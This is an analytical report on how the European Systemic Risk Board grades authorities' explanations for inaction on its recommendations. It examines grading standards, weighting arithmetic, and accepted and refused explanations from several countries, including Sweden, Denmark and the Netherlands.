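In its handbook, the ESRB asks for a "complete and well-reasoned" explanation. Its one example of a reason that may be enough is that the request concerns a risk that does not affect the addressee. A supervisor in a country with almost no foreign-currency loans, for instance, could explain that it had no need to restrict them. The handbook gives no other examples, so each team has to decide whether other reasons, such as a change in the economy, are good enough.

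The wording has since varied. In its February 2025 report on commercial property, the ESRB asked for a "detailed and adequate" justification of any inaction or departure from the recommendation, including delays, and it used the same definition in January 2026. "Adequate" is the word in Article 17, but it is vaguer than "well-reasoned" because it doesn't specify what the justification must be adequate for. The reference to departures also widens the grade, since an addressee that did something other than what the ESRB had asked could receive full marks for a good reason, rather than a middling grade for an incomplete measure.

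In June 2026 the ESRB returned to the handbook's wording but extended the grade "sufficiently explained" to late reports, if the addressee sufficiently justified the delay. The grade therefore no longer always means that an addressee did nothing, because an addressee that did everything the ESRB asked but reported late can also receive it. Under the June standards, a late report with a good excuse would have scored higher than a punctual one that lacked some unimportant information.

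The ESRB did not explain these changes. They probably matter less than each team's implementation standards for a particular request.

### Where does a weak explanation belong?

Some of those standards leave a gap. For the analysis of obstacles to a common cyber response, the June 2026 team reserved "insufficiently explained" for an authority that had done no analysis and had failed "to provide any justification". Neither that grade nor "sufficiently explained" would suit an authority that had done no analysis and gave a poor reason. The team's standards for reporting avoid this problem because the failing grade covers both missing and inadequate justifications.

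The January 2026 standards also have no grade for a weak reason. If the European Banking Authority issued no guidelines, it would be graded "sufficiently explained" if it gave an adequate justification and "non-compliant" if it gave no reasons. The team reserved "insufficiently explained" for a failure to return the reporting template at all.

In these cases a team can still use the general grading scale, where the ESRB defines "insufficiently explained" as an explanation that does not justify the inaction. Confusing that grade with "non-compliant" would not change a score, since both are worth 0. The greater danger is that a team without a written description of an inadequate reason may find it easier to accept a doubtful one than to defend a refusal.

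The January team wrote a tighter standard for its request that authorities sign memoranda of understanding. An authority without one could earn "sufficiently explained" in three ways:

- by providing evidence that no foreign branch in its country mattered for financial stability
- by stating that it could already obtain all the information it needed, because no legal obstacle prevented sharing
- by stating that it had neither made nor received a reasoned request for information.

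An authority that offered none of these justifications would be graded "insufficiently explained". An outsider could easily apply this list, but it is not very demanding, since only one of the three justifications requires evidence. Such a list is also harder to write for a one-off request to a single addressee, whose reasons may be unlike anyone else's.

### The European Banking Authority's missing guidelines

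The request to the European Banking Authority shows how an accepted explanation can affect an overall grade. The preamble to the ESRB's *Recommendation of the European Systemic Risk Board of 26 September 2019* (2019) notes that EU law had a framework for authorities to share information when supervising individual banks, but none for macroprudential purposes.

The ESRB therefore wanted the Authority's guidelines to list the minimum information to share about foreign branches, such as the branch's assets and liabilities and the parent bank's capital and funding.

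The Authority issued no guidelines. According to the ESRB, this was because national authorities had rarely exchanged such information, nobody had identified or reported a specific obstacle to doing so, and exchanges ran smoothly under the existing rules. The assessment team agreed and added that avoiding redundant rules was in the spirit of simplification. It asked the Authority to reconsider issuing guidelines if problems appeared.

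The small number of exchanges gives the Authority only weak evidence that guidelines were unnecessary, because the lack of guidelines may have discouraged exchanges. In the same report, the ESRB attributes the few exchanges found by the 2021 interim assessment partly to that lack.

Most national authorities said they already had access to the information they needed, which is better support for the Authority's explanation. A shortage would harm them directly, so their view deserves some weight. But under the team's standards, a host authority that said this could also get full marks for not requesting information. It was reasonable for the team to accept the Authority's explanation, although the evidence for it was mostly what the addressees had said about themselves.

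The team judged the Authority's other task, monitoring the exchanges, "largely compliant", which is worth 0.75. It had given the guidelines a weight of 70% and the monitoring 30%, so the overall score was:

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.925

This is above the cut-off of 0.9, and the Authority was therefore "fully compliant", although it had not received that grade for either request.

The team gave the guidelines 70% of the weight because it considered them more important to the recommendation's aims. It then accepted that they were unnecessary, but still counted the full 70% in the Authority's favour. Giving more weight to the request the Authority declined therefore raised its overall grade, which would have been only "largely compliant" if the guidelines had carried less than 60%.

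The Authority could have scored lower by issuing incomplete guidelines than it did by issuing none. The team's standards for full compliance required the minimum list, reporting formats, principles for effective exchange and a template memorandum. Guidelines with only the minimum list would have been graded "materially non-compliant", worth 0.25. With the same monitoring, the overall score would have been 0.4, at the very bottom of "partially compliant". The Authority might still have matched the score it got by issuing nothing, but only by justifying the omissions as a departure from the recommendation.

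### Which label should the result carry?

A score of 0.925 also falls within the band for "sufficiently explained", and the ESRB's handbook gives no rule for choosing between the two labels. The January 2026 team chose by its own rule, which reserved "sufficiently explained" for addressees that had received that grade for every part.

The rule is reasonable up to a point, because the Authority had done some monitoring and "inaction" would not have described its whole response. Oddly, though, the Authority was labelled "fully compliant" because it did some monitoring, though not enough for full marks. If it had done no monitoring either, and had justified that too, readers could have seen from its overall grade that it had not acted.

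Teams have also given the same request different labels. The ESRB had asked Luxembourg to use non-binding mortgage limits until it could introduce binding ones, but Luxembourg went straight to binding limits. In March 2021 the ESRB accepted Luxembourg's explanation and, after adding the marks for proportionality and reporting, graded the request "fully compliant". In September 2023 it again accepted the explanation and gave full marks for the other two elements, but graded the request "sufficiently explained". Both labels are worth 1, so the score was the same, but a reader comparing the tables could think that something had changed.

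### Leaving accepted inaction out of the average

The ESRB could instead exclude a request from the calculation when it accepts the reasons for inaction. It already excludes requests that do not apply, such as the one that Finland could not carry out without a change in the law. The table compares the two methods for the European Banking Authority and for the handbook's imaginary supervisor, which sufficiently explained its inaction on the second part of recommendation B.

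| Result | Accepted inaction counts as 1 | Accepted inaction is left out |
|---|---|---|
| European Banking Authority, overall | 0.925, fully compliant | 0.75, largely compliant |
| Imaginary supervisor, recommendation B | 0.58, partially compliant | 0.375, materially non-compliant |
| Imaginary supervisor, overall | 0.79, largely compliant | 0.73, largely compliant |

For the Authority, only the monitoring remains. For the supervisor, the score for B becomes the average of the other two parts, (0.5 + 0.25) ÷ 2. Leaving a request out of the average can never raise a score, because accepted inaction already earns the maximum. The score stays the same for an addressee that carried out everything else perfectly. An addressee with good reasons for declining every request would have no average, but "sufficiently explained" would describe its response accurately.

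The argument for the present method is that the law treats acting and explaining as equally valid responses. If the ESRB left accepted inaction out of the grade, acting could earn a higher grade than explaining. With complete guidelines and the same monitoring, the Authority would have scored 0.925 and been "fully compliant", whereas a good explanation would have left it "largely compliant". An addressee that cared about its grade would then have a reason to publish guidelines that nobody needed.

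Excluding requests could also penalise addressees for problems with the recommendation. Circumstances may change after the ESRB adopts it, as they did when the pandemic meant that tighter mortgage rules could do harm, or the ESRB may have asked for something unnecessary. An addressee that explains this well has arguably done more for financial stability than one that complies without thinking. The remaining requests may also be a poor basis for a grade. The Authority's grade would have depended entirely on its monitoring, which the team considered less important than the guidelines.

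On the other hand, the present method makes the overall grade less informative. An addressee can be graded "fully compliant" because it did what the ESRB asked or because it had no need to, so a reader can't tell from the grade alone whether the guidelines exist. The ESRB acknowledged a version of this problem in March 2021, when it cautioned that the high grades in its housing assessment had to be read alongside the fact that countries had acted on only seven of 17 requests.

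The current method also lets a good explanation for one request make up for poor work on another. The imaginary supervisor's reasons for not acting on the second part of B are unrelated to its results on the other two parts, but they raise B by a whole grade.

The legal argument justifies keeping the value of 1 for judging whether an addressee met its duty under Article 17, but not using the same average to describe how well the addressee carried out the requests it acted on. The ESRB could publish a second result for that purpose without collecting new information. The Authority's entry would then show that it had met its duty to act or explain, was largely compliant with the one request it acted on, and had declined the other for accepted reasons. The ESRB has already done part of this in its housing reports, where it coloured the grades in the summary tables according to whether the country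 had acted.

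## Which explanations have been accepted, and which refused?

In its September 2023 report on mortgage risks, the ESRB accepted Luxembourg's and Sweden's reasons for inaction and refused those of the Netherlands and Denmark. Belgium acted, but not as the ESRB had asked, and lost some marks for it.

For Belgium, Denmark, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, the ESRB's *Implementation standards for country-specific Recommendations* (2023) reserved the grade "sufficiently explained" for a country whose own assessments "clearly indicate" that new or tighter mortgage limits would be disproportionate at the time. The standard for refusing an explanation was less useful because, for Denmark and Luxembourg, it covered only a country that had made no assessment and offered no justification, and left out a country that offered a poor justification. The ESRB's decisions are a better guide to what it accepts.

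### Luxembourg: a stronger measure on the way

In 2019 the ESRB asked Luxembourg to set non-binding mortgage limits as an interim step. Luxembourg did not set them because it was concentrating on legislation for binding limits. In January 2021 it introduced a binding loan-to-value limit that varied by type of borrower, and the assessment team accepted this as a good reason for having no interim limits.

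The reason does not meet the written standard, because Luxembourg had not shown that interim limits would be disproportionate. Accepting it was still sensible, because both kinds of limit had the same aim and the more demanding kind was by then in place.

The team also judged the explanation knowing that the legislation had passed. For about a year and a half after the recommendation, until the binding limit came, Luxembourg had neither a binding nor a non-binding limit. If the legislation had stalled, as it did in Finland, the same explanation would have looked much weaker. Finland's non-binding limit shows that an interim measure was a realistic option.

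By the period the 2023 report covered, Luxembourg's binding limit was already in force and interim limits no longer had a purpose. The team counted the inaction as sufficiently explained, though it could have marked the request as not applicable, as it did with Finland's request for binding limits.

### Sweden: borrowers who could cope

The ESRB asked Sweden to tighten its limits if monitoring showed that a significant or increasing share of new borrowers might be unable to service their debt after a downturn. Sweden kept its existing rules, a loan-to-value limit and two amortisation requirements (rules on how quickly borrowers must pay back the loan itself).

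The decision was based on a report the Swedish government had commissioned from Finansinspektionen (FI), the country's financial supervisor. FI found that people with mortgages tended to have much higher incomes than the average household, and that most new borrowers could keep paying even if their finances weakened. The assessment team accepted the inaction because borrowers were resilient and had enough financial margin to absorb a rise in interest rates.

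FI's own figures were less reassuring than this conclusion. Its survey of new borrowers between late August and early October 2022 found that they had less money left over each month than those of 2021. The share of single borrowers who would run a deficit if they lost their income had tripled in a year. FI's stress tests suggested that roughly 5% of new borrowers could be spending more than they earned towards the end of 2023, or almost 14% in a more severe scenario. On average, new borrowers owed 321% of their gross annual income, slightly less than the year before but still the second-highest figure since the survey began.

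A stricter team could have decided that these results met the condition for tightening, because the request mentioned an "increasing" share of vulnerable borrowers as well as a significant one. The team called the tripling a cause for concern but gave more weight to the finding that most borrowers were safe.

FI also argued that changing the amortisation rules would not help households with high electricity bills, and that softening them would work against monetary policy. These arguments against relaxing the rules have little bearing on whether to tighten them.

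### The Netherlands: help for first-time buyers

The ESRB asked the Netherlands to lower its legal limit on the loan-to-value ratio, which had been 100% since 2018. At that level, even a small fall in house prices may leave a buyer owing more than the home is worth.

The Dutch government did not lower the limit. Its coalition agreement ruled out a further reduction because this could make it harder for first-time buyers to enter the market. The government added that it had already reduced the limit from 106% to 100%, and that tax reforms and a requirement to repay mortgages within 30 years had also lowered the risk.

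The assessment team refused the explanation, mainly because the government had provided no assessment showing that further tightening was not needed. The available evidence suggested that it was. House prices had risen sharply, and the share of new loans above 90% of the home's value was still high, though declining. The Dutch central bank had also warned that banks and households were particularly vulnerable to a fall in prices.

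In the remedial dialogue, the Dutch representatives stressed that affordable housing was a priority, but did not dispute the team's conclusions about financial stability. They disagreed with the team about how much the risk mattered compared with access to housing. The team thought macroprudential tools should primarily serve financial stability. If the ESRB had accepted the Dutch explanation, it would have given full marks for a decision to leave a financial risk in place for other reasons.

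The refusal cost the Netherlands little, since it was still "largely compliant" overall.

### Denmark: falling prices and older rules

The ESRB asked Denmark to tighten its limits on borrowers and to raise the legal minimum down payment if monitoring showed that the risks warranted it. The Danish authorities at first answered neither request. They explained that a caretaker government had been in office since the general election of 1 November 2022, the day after the reporting deadline. They still did not supply the missing information during the remedial dialogue in March 2023.

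When the team gave them a last opportunity, the authorities replied that they had adopted no measures because other factors were already containing the risk. House prices were falling, and debt was lower relative to GDP than before the financial crisis. They also listed four sets of rules already in force:

- the "supervisory diamond" of 2014, a set of benchmarks for lenders
- a down payment requirement from 2015
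- guidelines from 2016 on lending in areas where prices were rising quickly
- guidelines from 2018 to keep highly indebted borrowers out of interest-only loans with variable rates.

The team rejected the argument about prices because prices fell after the period it was assessing, October 2021 to October 2022. The fall could not explain why the authorities had done nothing while prices were still high.

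It rejected the older rules because all four were already in place when the ESRB made its recommendation in June 2019. The ESRB had judged the risk too high despite them, and if they had been enough, their effect would already have been visible. This argument is strong because without it, an addressee could answer any recommendation by describing the situation that prompted it.

The team did not respond separately to the comparison with the financial crisis, but debt can be dangerous even when it is lower than before an earlier crash. Denmark's own monitoring had shown that household debt was 241% of income in 2021, the highest ratio in Europe. Interest-only loans made up 47% of outstanding mortgage debt. More than half of new lending, by value, went to borrowers who owed over four times their income. The team graded Denmark "materially non-compliant" on both requests.

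### Belgium: a different measure with the same aim

Belgium's central bank defended its non-binding expectations as more flexible than the binding limits the ESRB had asked for. Lenders could consider a wealthy client's financial assets when granting a buy-to-let loan, and could still lend to young borrowers within a tolerance margin, the share of new loans allowed to exceed the limit.

The concern for young borrowers resembles the Dutch government's concern for first-time buyers, but Belgium designed a measure to take account of it, whereas the Netherlands gave it as a reason to leave its limit unchanged. The Belgian approach also reduced the share of loans with high loan-to-value ratios, a result the team could check.

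The expectations took effect at about the time Flanders abolished a generous tax advantage for home buyers, so it is uncertain how much of the fall they caused. The Belgian authorities themselves advised caution in interpreting what had happened since.

The team accepted the explanation only in part. It graded Belgium "largely compliant" and advised it to consider binding limits if lenders ignored the expectations.

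Luxembourg also had a reasonable argument for doing less than the ESRB wanted. Its binding regime lacked limits based on borrowers' income, which it had considered but decided might deepen a downturn at a time of rising interest rates and inflation. The team thought that such limits could still help to reduce household debt, and graded Luxembourg "largely compliant" on this request too.

### What do the assessors seem to look for?

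The team's reasoning in individual cases suggests four tests for an explanation, though the ESRB has not published them as a list.

- Does the reason concern the risk behind the request?
- Does analysis support it?
- Does it apply to the period under review?
- Does it add anything to what the ESRB knew when it made the recommendation?

The table applies the tests to the main reasons in the 2023 report.

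| Reason | Concerns the risk | Supported by analysis | Fits the period | New since 2019 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg: binding limits on the way | Yes | No, but the limits followed | Limits already in force | Yes | Accepted |
| Sweden: resilient borrowers | Yes | Yes, with mixed findings | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
| Netherlands: access for first-time buyers | No | No | Yes | Unclear | Refused |
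| Denmark: falling house prices | Yes | No | No | Yes | Refused |
| Denmark: existing rules | Yes | No | Yes | No | Refused |

Analysis seems to matter most, since the team accepted only one explanation without it, Luxembourg's, where the promised limits were already in place. It is also the test closest to the written standard, which requires an assessment. The test about the period follows from the ESRB's stated approach of judging only what happened before the reporting deadline. The first test comes from the team's comments on the Netherlands, and the last from its comments on Denmark.

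Five reasons judged by one team are not much to generalise from. Each refused explanation also failed more than one test, so it is hard to know whether a single failure would have been enough for refusal.

### Did the assessors treat Sweden and Denmark alike?

Both countries pointed to changing market conditions. Sweden cited higher inflation, rising interest rates and declining house prices in support of its decision, and Denmark cited falling prices. If the team had given Sweden credit for the downturn but told Denmark that the same downturn had come too late, it would have applied two standards.

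The dates make this suspicion reasonable. The Danish housing market had begun to cool in the third quarter of 2022, before the reporting period ended. In Sweden, the average value of homes bought by new borrowers in the autumn of 2022 was less than 1% below the figure in the previous year's survey, so prices had not fallen far. The ESRB took account of each country's position in the economic cycle during the period but excluded the slowdown that followed, and in the autumn of 2022 the two were hard to separate.

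However, Sweden's explanation would have been accepted even without the market conditions. FI had studied whether borrowers could repay, which was the condition in the ESRB's request, and had collected much of its evidence within the reporting period. Denmark's government offered no comparable study. Price falls also had little to do with the first of the ESRB's two requests to Denmark, which depended on borrowers' ability to service their debt. They were more relevant to the second, for larger down payments, which depended on whether homes had become more overvalued, but their timing was wrong.

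Denmark could have made a better case. According to the ESRB's account of its monitoring, household debt had been falling relative to income since 2008, lending to households had grown only modestly during the pandemic, and an increasing share of new loans was below 60% of the home's value. The government did not base its explanation on these findings, and the team seems to have graded the explanation Denmark gave rather than the best one available.

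The different results are therefore defensible, but the team was generous to Sweden. The standard for Denmark's equivalent request required an assessment to show clearly that tighter limits would be disproportionate. FI showed that most borrowers could cope without them, which is a weaker claim.

### Germany and Austria in 2024

In July 2024 the ESRB accepted three more explanations for inaction, two from Germany and one from Austria, and refused none. All five assessors had also been on the 2023 team, so new assessors cannot explain any change in approach. The reporting deadline this time was June 2023, so the period included the slowdown in the housing market.

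Germany had not introduced the limit on loan-to-value ratios that the ESRB recommended in December 2021. Instead, in January 2022, its authorities publicly urged lenders to be careful. They later justified this with data from a credit broker, which showed the average ratio on new loans had fallen from 83% in 2019 to 76% in the first half of 2022 and 73% in the second half. A survey by BaFin, the financial supervisor, also found lower ratios, and banks reported tightening lending standards.

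This explanation passes the four tests, but the analysis was limited. The team acknowledged that a single broker's data might not represent the whole market. Much of the evidence also came after the decision. When the authorities chose a public appeal over a limit, the housing market was still growing strongly, and most of the 2022 fall in ratios had yet to happen. The data therefore support keeping to the decision in 2023 more strongly than they support the original choice.

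Germany's explanation is harder to reconcile with the written standard. The ESRB's *Implementation standards for country-specific recommendations* (2024) again required assessments that "clearly indicate" that a limit would be disproportionate. The team found only that the data "seem to indicate" that ratios had not worsened. A limit is also hard to describe as disproportionate because the team wrote that it would be prudent and was unlikely to do significant harm, since ratios were already well below any level that Germany might choose.

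The second German explanation does not fit the pattern. The ESRB had asked for limits based on borrowers' income if monitoring showed they were needed. In mid-2022 BaFin surveyed lenders and found that borrowers' total debt had fallen relative to income, but that their regular payments had risen. Lenders had used inconsistent definitions, and the authorities argued the results were too unreliable to justify even a non-binding limit. The team agreed that inaction was "prudent and reasonable".

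The Netherlands failed and Germany succeeded partly because the ESRB worded its requests differently. It had asked the Netherlands to lower its limit without attaching a condition, so the Dutch government had to show that a tighter limit was unnecessary, and it could not. The request to Germany applied only if monitoring revealed a need for a limit, which nobody could show. There is also a practical argument for waiting, because a limit based on poor data may be too loose to help or so tight that it excludes people who could afford their loans.

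But an addressee should not benefit from poor monitoring, especially if monitoring is its own responsibility. The ESRB had separately asked Germany to monitor these risks closely, and graded it only "largely compliant" because of problems with the data. It then accepted the same problems as a reason for not introducing income-based limits, and gave Germany the top grade. The ESRB would have done better to accept the explanation for a fixed period, until the results of a new data collection were usable. Lenders had sent the Bundesbank the first of these data in May 2023.

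The accepted explanation also raised the result for the two requests together. They had equal weight, and their scores of 0.78 and 1 average 0.89. The ESRB graded the pair "fully compliant", although 0.89 is just below the cut-off of 0.9. Germany's overall grade would have been the same either way.

Austria's explanation was better supported. The ESRB had recommended that Austria first consider whether its new limits on borrowers were enough, and then make banks hold more capital against mortgage risks. Austria argued that the limits were enough. It had found a high risk from new lending but only a medium risk from loans already on banks' books. Binding limits had applied to new mortgages since August 2022, and the share of loans that exceeded them was falling. Banks were also building up other capital buffers, with one increase in January 2023 and another due in January 2024.

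Limits on borrowers reduce the risk from new loans, while extra capital helps banks absorb losses on existing loans. If the older loans were fairly safe and the limits were working, Austria had less need for a special mortgage buffer. The team asked for more evidence during the remedial dialogue and concluded that the risk from existing loans was low enough. Like Luxembourg, Austria had another measure that addressed the risk, but it also supplied an assessment.

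The ESRB warned that Austria might still need capital measures, or different limits, if its existing limits failed to keep lending standards sound. Austria's switch to non-binding limits in July 2025 removed part of the basis for its explanation. A capital buffer it introduced that month applies to loans to construction and property companies, not household mortgages. Germany halved its mortgage buffer from 2% to 1% in May 2025 because it judged that risks were declining.

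The *Annual Report 2025* lists the assessments the ESRB completed between April 2025 and March 2026 and those it expected to carry out in 2026. Neither list includes the recommendations on German and Austrian mortgages, although both countries' second reports were due by June 2025.

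## How often are explanations accepted?

The ESRB accepts almost every explanation for inaction, except in housing. Seven published assessments on other subjects contain 104 accepted explanations and no refusals. In its September 2023 and July 2024 housing reports, it accepted five explanations and refused two or three, depending on how the requests are counted.

This difference probably has more to do with the requests than with how strict the assessors are. Most recommendations go to every country, including those that barely face the risk. The housing recommendations go only to countries where the ESRB has already found a housing risk, so an addressee can't easily reply that it doesn't have one.

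### Individual requests

The table counts grades for individual requests. "Accepted" means the team graded the response "sufficiently explained". "Refused" means the team rejected the reasons for inaction, even if it then gave a grade from the scale for action, as it did with Denmark.

| Recommendation | Report | Grades | Inactions | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt moratoria | 2021 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
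| Margin calls | February 2023 | 55 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Real estate data gaps | February 2023 | 32 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Housing risks | September 2023 | 17 | 4 or 5 | 2 | 2 or 3 |
| Cross-border measures | August 2024 | 201 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Commercial property | February 2025 | 104 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Foreign bank branches | January 2026 | 66 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Cyber incidents | June 2026 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

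Several of these figures depend on what to count. By one count of the September 2023 housing report, countries acted on 13 of 18 requests, the ESRB did not assess one, and it accepted the explanations for inaction on two of the other four. But the team rejected the reasons for inaction on three requests, one Dutch and two Danish, so this count must treat one of these three as an incomplete action. Counting it as inaction gives two acceptances out of five. The July 2024 report on Germany and Austria, which is not in the table, would add three acceptances and no refusals.

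In its report on real estate data, the ESRB did not publish each country's grades for individual requests, but it described the responses to some of them. It had asked 30 national authorities to monitor investment in commercial property, such as offices and shops. Fourteen had all or nearly all of the indicators it wanted, and three had only some. The other 13 had not set up this monitoring because such investment was not a significant source of financing in their countries, and the team accepted this explanation from all of them.

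A related request asked for more detailed data on the same investments. The team accepted the same reason from 13 authorities, but the table omits these cases to avoid counting the reason twice. Another 16 authorities collected at least some of the data. The remaining one of the 30 may be a refusal that the published figures do not show.

The cross-border recommendation is about reciprocation, where one country applies another's measure to its own banks' lending in that other country. Without it, foreign banks could undercut domestic banks subject to stricter rules. In August 2024 the ESRB accepted explanations from 16 countries and the ECB for not reciprocating. The remaining acceptance of the 18 in the table is for Ireland, which did reciprocate but was graded "sufficiently explained" on the request about timing.

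The table leaves out the assessments on countercyclical buffers (extra capital that banks build up in good times), the March 2021 housing assessment, the ESRB's December 2021 report on cross-border measures, and earlier reports on other parts of the margin-call and debt-moratoria recommendations.

### Overall grades

Accepted inaction appears much less often in the overall grades. In January 2026, only three of the ESRB's 33 addressees were graded "sufficiently explained" overall: Bulgaria, Liechtenstein and Slovakia. In August 2024, only one of 31, the ECB, received that grade. None of the 99 overall grades in the reports on real estate data, commercial property, debt moratoria and cyber incidents was for inaction.

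In total, four of the 163 overall grades were for accepted inaction. In the same six reports, the ESRB accepted 64 explanations for individual requests. Most of these are not reflected in the overall grades because teams usually give the overall grade "sufficiently explained" only to addressees that took no action at all.

The report on margin calls is an exception. Each addressee received only one request, so its grade for that request was also its overall grade. Of the 55 addressees, 40 were graded "sufficiently explained".

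### Why did 27 of 31 authorities do nothing?

In January 2026 the ESRB graded 27 of 31 authorities "sufficiently explained" on exchanging information about foreign bank branches. Only Austria, Belgium, France and Slovenia were "fully compliant". This result largely reflects how the request worked, rather than widespread inaction.

The authority in a bank's home country had to share information if the host country sent a reasoned request, and the host had to send one only if it needed the information. Between 2021 and 2024, the team found just two cases of authorities exchanging information purely for macroprudential purposes. One was a single exchange about reciprocating a measure, and the other was a yearly exchange about one branch that mattered for financial stability in the host country.

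The team graded every authority twice, as a home authority and as a host, and gave the two roles equal weight. Austria and France had acted as home authorities, and Belgium and Slovenia as hosts. All four received "sufficiently explained" for their other role. If each role is counted separately, 58 of the 62 grades were for accepted inaction.

Twenty-nine of the 31 had no request to answer as home authorities. Under the team's standards, this was a sufficient explanation, so the assessors had no decision to judge.

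Host authorities had more choice. They could show that they had no branch relevant for financial stability, or declare, without proof, that they already had all the information they needed. A branch could be relevant if, for example, it had more than 2% of the market for certain kinds of exposure. About half of the authorities had identified at least one relevant branch, but only two had requested information, which leaves at least a dozen that had identified a relevant branch and made no request.

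The authorities may well have had enough information. Almost all said that existing exchanges between supervisors also met their macroprudential needs, particularly exchanges in supervisory colleges, where the supervisors of a cross-border bank work together. In some countries the same institution handles both supervision and macroprudential policy.

The same report covered cooperation agreements. The team graded 27 authorities "fully compliant" because they had signed agreements. It accepted the explanation from the other four (Bulgaria, Liechtenstein, Slovenia and Slovakia) that they could already exchange information freely.

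The grades overstate the difference between the two groups. The agreements were not specifically about macroprudential policy, and the team had no firm evidence that anyone had used them to exchange macroprudential information about branches, as the ESRB had intended. The team also gave authorities credit for agreements they had not mentioned in their reports, and this could be enough for a grade of "fully compliant".

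### The same situation under another label

The number of acceptances also depends on how a team labels a request whose condition never arose. In its August 2024 assessment, the ESRB checked whether countries had asked for reciprocation of their own measures, which they only needed to do if they thought it necessary. The team marked this request "not applicable" for 23 of the 30 countries, and did the same for 29 countries on a similar request about older measures.

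The team left these requests out of the score, explaining that a zero would be unfair to the country concerned and a 1 would be unfair to the others. That is a good reason, but the January 2026 team gave a 1 in much the same situation.

The table would contain 52 more acceptances if the August 2024 team had done the same, and 27 fewer if the January 2026 team had instead marked the information exchange "not applicable" for the 27 authorities. Those authorities' overall scores would not have changed, because all of them also scored 1 on cooperation agreements.

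### Three kinds of accepted inaction

An addressee may do nothing because the risk is absent, because the condition for acting never arose, or because it decided the action was unnecessary. Only in the last case has it declined to do something it could have been expected to do. The next table sorts the explanations by these reasons and includes the July 2024 housing report.

| Reason for inaction | Accepted | Refused |
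|---|---|---|
| The risk was absent or very small | 29 | 0 |
| The condition for acting never arose | 27 | 0 |
| The addressee judged the action unnecessary | 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Mixed or other reasons | 43 | 0 |

In 29 cases, countries explained their inaction by saying that the risk was absent or very small. Sixteen of these were countries that did not reciprocate other countries' measures, and 13 were countries that did not monitor commercial property investment. All 29 explanations were accepted, but the evidence was stronger in the first group because countries may exempt banks whose exposures are below a set threshold, and an assessor can compare a bank's lending with that threshold.

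The 13 authorities had to show that a type of investment was unimportant in their countries. The assessors relied on information from the authorities, and the ESRB did not check the quality of their data. The recommendation was meant to fill gaps in data on property markets, so some authorities may have had little evidence that the investments were small. The explanation is still plausible for many countries, and building a detailed monitoring system for a market that hardly exists would be wasteful.

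In 27 cases the condition never arose, because the authority neither made nor received a request for information. An acceptance rate means little here, because as home authorities they had nothing to refuse. As hosts, they also differed in a way that the table doesn't show. Some had no relevant branch, while others had one and decided that they did not need more information. The ESRB did not publish how many gave each reason, so these hosts can't be moved to the other rows.

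Explanations that an action was unnecessary best show how the ESRB treats a refusal to act. It accepted ten of 12, or ten of 13 if both Danish requests count, which is roughly 80% either way. Five of the ten come from the housing reports. The other five are the European Banking Authority's explanation for not issuing guidelines and those from four authorities that saw no need for cooperation agreements.

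Some of the housing requests were conditional too. Sweden had to tighten its limits only if enough borrowers were vulnerable. Deciding whether enough were vulnerable required judgement, whereas anyone can check whether a letter requesting information has arrived. A team that treated both simply as unmet conditions would miss that Sweden's explanation depended on a judgement about its borrowers.

The 80% rate is also probably too high for difficult cases. The four authorities without cooperation agreements only had to state that they could already share information. The ESRB accepted six of the other eight or nine explanations, which is between two-thirds and three-quarters. With so few cases, one different decision would change the rate by more than ten percentage points.

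The remaining 43 explanations are harder to classify. Forty come from the report on margin calls, which are demands for more collateral when markets move. Large calls during a crisis can drain firms of cash, and the ESRB wanted authorities to help steer international discussions on reducing this risk. It accepted inaction from authorities that showed either that the business was too small in their markets, which limits the risk, or that they had no access to the international bodies concerned and so could not do what the ESRB had asked. Its report gives no separate figures for the two reasons.

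The other three are Ireland's explanation about timing, the ECB's in August 2024 and one from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The ECB can impose stricter capital requirements than national authorities do, but it had not used this power during the period. The team thought "sufficiently explained" was the most suitable grade.

In February 2023, Eurostat had not yet proposed legislation on commercial property statistics, but the ESRB graded this "sufficiently explained" because Eurostat's work so far could form the basis for a law. Two years later, Eurostat had done more work and announced a plan for a proposal, but the ESRB gave its response to the same request a lower grade, "largely compliant". The ESRB had reason to expect more the second time, because the first assessment covered an interim report and the second a final one. In effect, accepting the explanation in 2023 only gave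 Eurostat more time.

### Refusals that the count misses

The assessors may have disagreed with some of what they were told outside housing, even though there were no refusals there. If an addressee does part of what the ESRB asked and explains why it did not do the rest, the team may reject the explanation and still give a grade for action.

In August 2024, for example, the ESRB rejected an explanation from Finland. Norway required banks to hold an extra capital buffer of 4.5%, and the ESRB had recommended that other countries apply it to their banks' exposures in Norway. Finland applied only 3.5%, arguing that the full rate might overlap with another buffer and was not clearly proportionate for Finnish banks. The ESRB rejected this argument partly because the lower rate gave Finnish banks an advantage over their competitors in Norway, and it graded Finland "partially compliant" on that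 measure.

The team also accepted Finland's reasons for not reciprocating six other measures, for which the exposures were too small to matter. Neither the rejection nor the six acceptances appear in the first table, because the team combined them with Finland's other results into a single grade for the request. That grade is "fully compliant" in the ESRB's summary table but "largely compliant" in its detailed results.

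A grade can also hide a disagreement about the law. The ESRB wanted the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to revise the draft rules on stress tests for clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets. ESMA replied that the underlying law did not allow the change. After consulting the ESRB's lawyers, the assessment team concluded that the law did allow it. But the team took account of ESMA's legal difficulties and its other steps towards the same aim, and in February 2023 the ESRB graded ESMA "largely compliant".

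Some teams also ruled out the grade "insufficiently explained", or considered it unlikely, for certain requests. The margin-calls team marked it "not applicable" for the request on international discussions. An authority that had a material interest and access to the discussions but did nothing would have been graded "non-compliant". No authority received that grade, so allowing "insufficiently explained" would probably not have changed the result, but anyone counting only "insufficiently explained" grades would have missed a refusal. The real estate data team marked the grade "not applicable" for some requests and "unlikely" for others.

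Teams have also differed in how they grade accepted explanations. In its 2021 assessment of debt moratoria, the ESRB reserved "sufficiently explained" for an authority that justified leaving out a whole part of the reporting. If an authority had a good reason for omitting only some information, the team graded that part "largely compliant". Four countries received this grade for part of their reporting, although all 30 were "fully compliant" overall. The ESRB's wider definition of "sufficiently explained" in February 2025 also covers justified departures from a recommendation, so a similar gap could have received that grade under it.

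Final grades also leave out explanations that a team first refused and then accepted after receiving more information.

### Why a single acceptance rate would mislead

In total, the ESRB accepted 109 explanations and refused two or three, an acceptance rate of about 97% or 98%. This rate mostly reflects the requests with the most addressees. Two requests, on margin calls and on information about bank branches, account for 67 of the acceptances.

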